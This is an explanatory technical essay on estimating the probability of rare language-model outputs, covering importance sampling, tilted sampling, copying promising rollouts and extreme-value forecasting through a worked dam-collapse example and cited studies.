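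Repeating the request in fresh conversations and applying the Good-Turing estimate gives some idea of how many outcomes are missing from the lists. If three outcome classes each appear in only one of 20 lists, the next list should add about 0.15 new classes on average, or roughly one every seven lists. This estimates how much more the model would list if asked again. It doesn't measure the probability of the missing outcomes, and it can't detect an outcome that the model never lists.

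The probability of collapse also needs care, because a collapse that costs $1 billion adds $8.3 million to the expected loss at 0.0083, but $1 million at the 0.001 used in the original example. A model that writes probabilities to two decimal places can't express 0.001 and has to write 0.00 or 0.01. Asking for odds such as "1 in 2,000" at least makes smaller values possible.

Drawing from the table a thousand times would give about eight collapses, but that frequency adds no evidence because it only repeats the probability the model wrote. For a search, it is more efficient to skip the draws and ask for one rollout per line of the table, so that the collapse gets as many rollouts as the outcome in which nothing happens.

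### Asking only for unlikely outcomes

The threshold variant leaves out common outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold in steps to 0.001 for creative writing, diversity generally rose.

Lowering the threshold stopped helping sooner on questions with a limited set of answers. GPT-4.1's coverage was highest with a threshold near 0.1 and slightly lower at 0.01, and the share of correct answers also fell as the threshold got lower. Zhang and colleagues left out thresholds below 0.01 because the models often returned nothing. The consequences of a policy are more open-ended than the names of states, so a model may have more to write, but the results suggest that very low thresholds will also produce more implausible answers.

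In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for convincing but wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Only 34% of the solutions were wrong when the prompt asked for a single answer, compared with 89% when the model reasoned first and then wrote a list with probabilities. A tuned model asked for one unlikely outcome may similarly return a likely one, so it may help to ask for several unlikely outcomes at once.

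If we ask for five consequences of fewer inspections, each with a probability below 0.01, all five should be rare because the prompt required it, so we can't use the share of rare outcomes in the answers to estimate risk. The stated probabilities may also be unreliable, since a model that would otherwise give a collapse a probability of 0.02 might write 0.009 to meet the threshold. It is safer to use this prompt only to collect outcomes, then ask for the probability of each one in a new conversation that doesn't mention a threshold.

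## Estimating a rare outcome's probability from deliberately skewed samples

Importance sampling can correct for a prompt that makes collapses more common than usual. It draws samples from a distribution that favours the rare event, then reweights them to estimate the event's original probability. Pollsters do something similar when they interview a small group at ten times its share of the population and then give each of its answers a tenth of the usual weight.

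### How the weights work

Let p(y) be the probability of a rollout y under the model and prompt we care about, and q(y) its probability under a skewed source, such as the same model with a prompt that mentions a wet winter. Each rollout gets the weight

w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

To estimate the probability of a collapse, we add up the weights of the rollouts that end in one and divide by the total number of rollouts. We sample a rollout y with probability q(y) and give it weight p(y)/q(y), so it contributes p(y) on average. The sum of these contributions over all possible rollouts that end in a collapse is the probability of a collapse under p.

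Suppose a collapse has probability 0.001 under the original prompt and 0.25 under the skewed source, which makes every account of a collapse more likely by the same factor. Each collapse then has a weight of 0.004. If 100 rollouts contain 25 collapses, the estimate is 25 × 0.004/100 = 0.001. Its standard error is about 17% of the probability. Plain sampling needs about 33,000 rollouts to get the same accuracy.

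*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) derives the ideal source. For the dam, it is the original distribution restricted to collapses and scaled up so its probabilities sum to 1. Every rollout would have a weight of 0.001, so a single one would give the right answer. We can't compute that scaling without already knowing the probability of a collapse, but the result still shows that a good source produces many collapses and keeps the different kinds in their original proportions.

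### Collapses that the skewed source misses

Suppose that under the original prompt, half of the collapses happen because water flows over the top of the dam and half because it erodes the foundation. The table compares three skewed sources that each give collapse a total probability of 0.25, while the true probability is 0.001.

| Overflow under q | Erosion under q | Average estimate | Standard error with 100 rollouts |
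|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.00017 |
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00050 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00009 |

The third source violates the support condition, which requires a source to give some probability to every text that counts toward the event. It never produces an erosion collapse, so its estimates settle on half the true value however many rollouts we draw, even though they have the smallest standard error. The second source meets the condition, but 37% of its batches of 100 rollouts contain no erosion collapse, and those batches look just like batches from the third source.

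Sampling cut-offs such as top-p and min-p can break the condition unnoticed, because they give many tokens a probability of zero. One safeguard is to draw some of the rollouts from the original distribution and compute the weights from the mixture. If half of the rollouts came from the original distribution, the third source would be correct on average. But an erosion collapse would appear only once in 4,000 rollouts, so most small batches would still miss it.

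Liu and colleagues set up two skewed sources to produce stories above a certain toxicity score, then widened the event's definition by lowering the threshold and reused the samples. At the lowest threshold, both sources gave estimates about 60% too low because they rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. Similarly, rollouts from a source aimed at dam collapses would give a poor estimate of the probability of a partial failure.

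### Token probabilities and long rollouts

Computing a weight requires the probability of every token in the rollout under both distributions, with the same temperature and cut-offs used for sampling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can calculate these probabilities, but a hosted model may return only text.

The weight of a rollout is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, the weights of long texts can span several orders of magnitude, so a few samples dominate the average. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) found during a training run that the standard deviation of the log weight grew roughly with the square root of the text's length.

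Suppose the log weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for 100-token rollouts. The standard deviation is then 2 for 400 tokens and 3 for 900. 10,000 weighted rollouts give about the same accuracy as 3,700 equally weighted ones at 100 tokens, 180 at 400 tokens and one at 900.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target to the source. For the probability of a collapse, their result gives a rough requirement of

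exp(d)/q(collapse)

where d is the divergence between the original model's accounts of collapses and the source's. If the accounts have the same distribution, d is 0 and the requirement is about 4 rollouts, compared with 1,000 for plain sampling. (These are the numbers at which estimates start to be usable, and an error of 17% takes more.) If the accounts differ by just 0.05 per token over 200 tokens, d is 10 and the requirement rises to about 88,000. The skewed source is then much worse than plain sampling, even though a quarter of its rollouts end in collapse.

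Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a small standard error computed from the sample is not a reliable sign that the estimate is accurate. They suggest checking that the largest weight is only a small share of the total, such as 1%. This check can also fail if the sample contains none of the texts with large weights.

Misclassified rollouts can also distort the estimate. In the example with 100 rollouts, a rollout in which the dam survives has a weight of about 1.33. If a grader mistakes one of them for a collapse, the estimate rises by 0.013, which is 13 times the true probability. Someone should therefore read every supposed collapse with an unusually large weight.

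### Tilted distributions and TinyStories

*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) was an early use of importance sampling with neural sequence models. It estimated the probability of future events in a sequence, with about a sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same amount of computation.

Dorman and colleagues applied the idea to whole texts. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, writes something very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length. A score of 1 corresponds to readers aged five or six, and a score of 14 to university students. Each text continued the same opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens.

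They favoured extreme scores by sampling from a tilted distribution:

p_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(−λφ(y))/Z(λ)

Here φ(y) is the readability score, λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative λ makes hard-to-read texts more likely. The formula is the same as the optimum of preference tuning, with −λφ(y) in place of R(y)/β.

Since nobody can draw from this distribution directly, Dorman and colleagues reached it through repeated edits. Their program picks a random point in the current text, deletes everything after it and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts the new version with probability

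min(1, exp(−λ × (new score − old score)))

With λ = −0.5, for example, the program always accepts an edit that raises the score, and has a 14% chance of accepting one that lowers it by four points. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method works without them, but it requires an interface that lets the model continue a partly written text.

One tilt covers only part of the range of scores, so they ran a series of increasingly strong tilts in both directions and combined the results. Neighbouring runs produce some texts with the same scores, and comparing how often each run produces them gives the relative sizes of the unknown Z(λ). Each text then gets the weight

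w(y) = 1/Σ_k (α_k × exp(−λ_k φ(y))/Z(λ_k))

where α_k is the share of all samples that came from run k. Before combining the runs, Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each one and removed tilts for which parallel runs disagreed.

They compared this with 4.2 million texts sampled directly. Both methods generated more than 400 million tokens, but the tilted runs yielded more usable texts, about 7 million, because an edit rewrites only half of a text on average. The combined estimate reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and was more precise in the tails. Still, for some of the rarest scores, doubling the length of the runs changed the estimate by almost 100%, so these values are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

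Many of the highest-scoring texts were gibberish. One introduced a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. The model assigned such texts fairly high probabilities, although no person would write them. An accurate estimate of how often a model produces a rare score can therefore reflect only a quirk of the model.

Dorman and colleagues warn that this method works poorly when the event is either true or false, because the tilt has no intermediate scores to favor. For the dam, a severity score from 0 for no damage to 10 for a collapse would be a better target. Strongly tilted runs also tend to get stuck on one extreme text. They rarely change how a text begins, since a cut near the beginning discards nearly everything that made the score extreme. If a missed crack in the first sentence causes the collapse, the runs may explore few other causes.

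### Copying promising rollouts

Liu and colleagues generate many texts in parallel from the original model instead of a skewed source. They pause at intervals to copy the texts that look promising and drop some of the others. Each text has a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 half-written rollouts about the dam each have a weight of 0.001, and 20 of them mention seepage. We copy these 20 until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00004, and thin the other 980 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00196. If 5% of the rollouts that mention seepage end in collapse, and none of the others do, we expect 25 collapses instead of the one we would expect without copying. The 25 collapses have a total weight of 25 × 0.00004 = 0.001.

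The estimate is correct on average however we choose the groups, but a poor choice makes it less precise. On one story prompt, more than a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for a toxic continuation. The three best-performing versions of the method used 14,336 samples per run, and over 40 runs their estimates averaged between 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.29 × 10⁻⁵. The standard deviations across runs were larger than the probability, so single runs were unreliable. For the same precision, two of these versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while the third needed almost as many. A version that grouped texts only by how toxic they already were needed over twice as many as direct sampling, because early toxicity was a poor predictor of how a story would end.

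Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report a larger reduction in sample size with importance sampling, which generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They estimated probabilities of around one in ten thousand with 500 samples. An event this rare would have only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 direct samples.

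But the evidence is weakest for the rarest events. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, in which a one-in-ten-thousand event has a 37% chance of not appearing, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which the outcome never appeared. Their method also requires the model's weights and a judge model to classify the outputs.

### From a few prompts to many

The methods described so far estimate an outcome's probability for one prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to predict the highest probability for any prompt in a much larger set. They draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples.

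One method scores each prompt as −ln(−ln p), where p is the measured probability that the model produces a given behaviour. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extends the line to estimate the scores of rarer prompts.

Suppose we describe the dam in 1,000 different ways. One description in a hundred gives a collapse a probability p of at least 0.0001, and one in a thousand gives it at least 0.001. −ln p therefore falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of descriptions, the highest p should be about 0.0056 among 10,000 descriptions and about 0.02 among 100,000. This forecast could help us decide whether writing more prompts is worth the effort.

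Jones and colleagues used samples of between 100 and 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores were normally distributed. In most of the tests, the behaviour was producing one exact sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation. Many different sentences can describe a dam collapsing, so someone would first need to estimate the probability of that outcome for each prompt by sampling.

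The forecast also assumes that future prompts resemble the ones tested. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Using only prompts and responses, they estimated how often randomly generated prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. At each step, their method keeps the most extreme tenth of the responses and searches near the prompts that led to them. In one case, 41% of the responses met the target threshold after three such steps, which gave an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.41 = 0.00041 from 3,700 responses. When they used a different model to generate the random prompts, estimates for the same behaviour changed by up to a factor of 100. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence."

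### The probability being estimated

All these methods measure how often a particular model writes something in response to particular prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without changing its meaning could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. If the estimated probability that a model writes about a dam collapse is 0.001 after "the city halves its dam inspections" and 0.00001 after "the city inspects its dams half as often", both estimates may be accurate for the model, even though the real risk of a collapse is the same under either wording.

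Importance sampling estimates the model's probability of an outcome, which tuning can push far below the real one. Suppose that real dams of a certain kind collapse with probability one in a thousand, but tuning has cut the model's probability to one in a million. A perfect estimator would return one in a million, which is a thousand times too low for real dams. This may be more misleading than finding no collapses in 3,000 ordinary rollouts, which would still leave an upper limit of about one in a thousand.

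*Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes between estimating the distribution of text, predicting a response and estimating the distribution of events. The appropriate probabilities can differ across the three tasks. When someone asks for a coin flip, "heads" may be the more common answer in text even though the coin is fair. The paper argues that text probabilities would match event probabilities only if the training data consisted entirely of faithful reports, in proportion to how often the events happen. It recommends having the model state the event's probability explicitly, which at least targets the right quantity.

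### Scoring the rollouts with a base model

Importance sampling can also estimate an outcome's probability under a model that did not generate the rollouts. We could draw rollouts from a tuned model with a prompt that makes collapses common, but use the base model's probability for p(y) in the weights. The result would estimate how often the base model's own rollouts end in collapse.

Computing a second set of weights from the tuned model's probabilities under the ordinary prompt would show how tuning had changed the probability of a collapse. If the same rollouts gave estimates of 0.001 for the base model and 0.000001 for the tuned one, tuning would have made collapses a thousand times less likely.

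This comparison would be hard with long rollouts. Base and tuned models write in different styles, and differences in style affect the weights as much as differences in outcome do. If the log probabilities the two models give to accounts of a collapse differ by 0.1 per token, exp(d) is about 7 for a 20-token summary but about 485 million for a 200-token rollout. The tuned model may also almost never write the rough or rambling accounts that make up part of the base model's collapses, so a sample of practical size would probably give too low an estimate for the base model. Comparing the models on outcomes described in a sentence or two is therefore more realistic.

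Even a perfect result would only undo the effect of tuning, and the base model's reporting bias would remain.

### What outside data adds

Reweighting rollouts to estimate the real probability of a collapse would require the numerator of each weight to be the real probability of the events in that rollout. This is the unknown we are trying to find, and the model's probabilities don't determine it. If 1 in 1,000 such dams collapses in one world and 1 in 100,000 in another, but people in the second world write a hundred times as much about each collapse, the text about collapses could be identical in both worlds, and so could a model trained on it. Any calculation that uses only the model would give the same answer in both, so it would be wrong in at least one.

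Records of real dams can supply the missing number. Suppose a register lists 10,000 similar dams whose inspections were halved, and four of them collapsed. The estimated probability of collapse is 0.0004, so if a quarter of the skewed rollouts end in collapse, each collapse should have an average weight of 0.0016. The total weight of the collapses then comes from the register, and the rollouts can suggest how a collapse might happen. With only four collapses on record, the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.001, and more rollouts will not narrow it.
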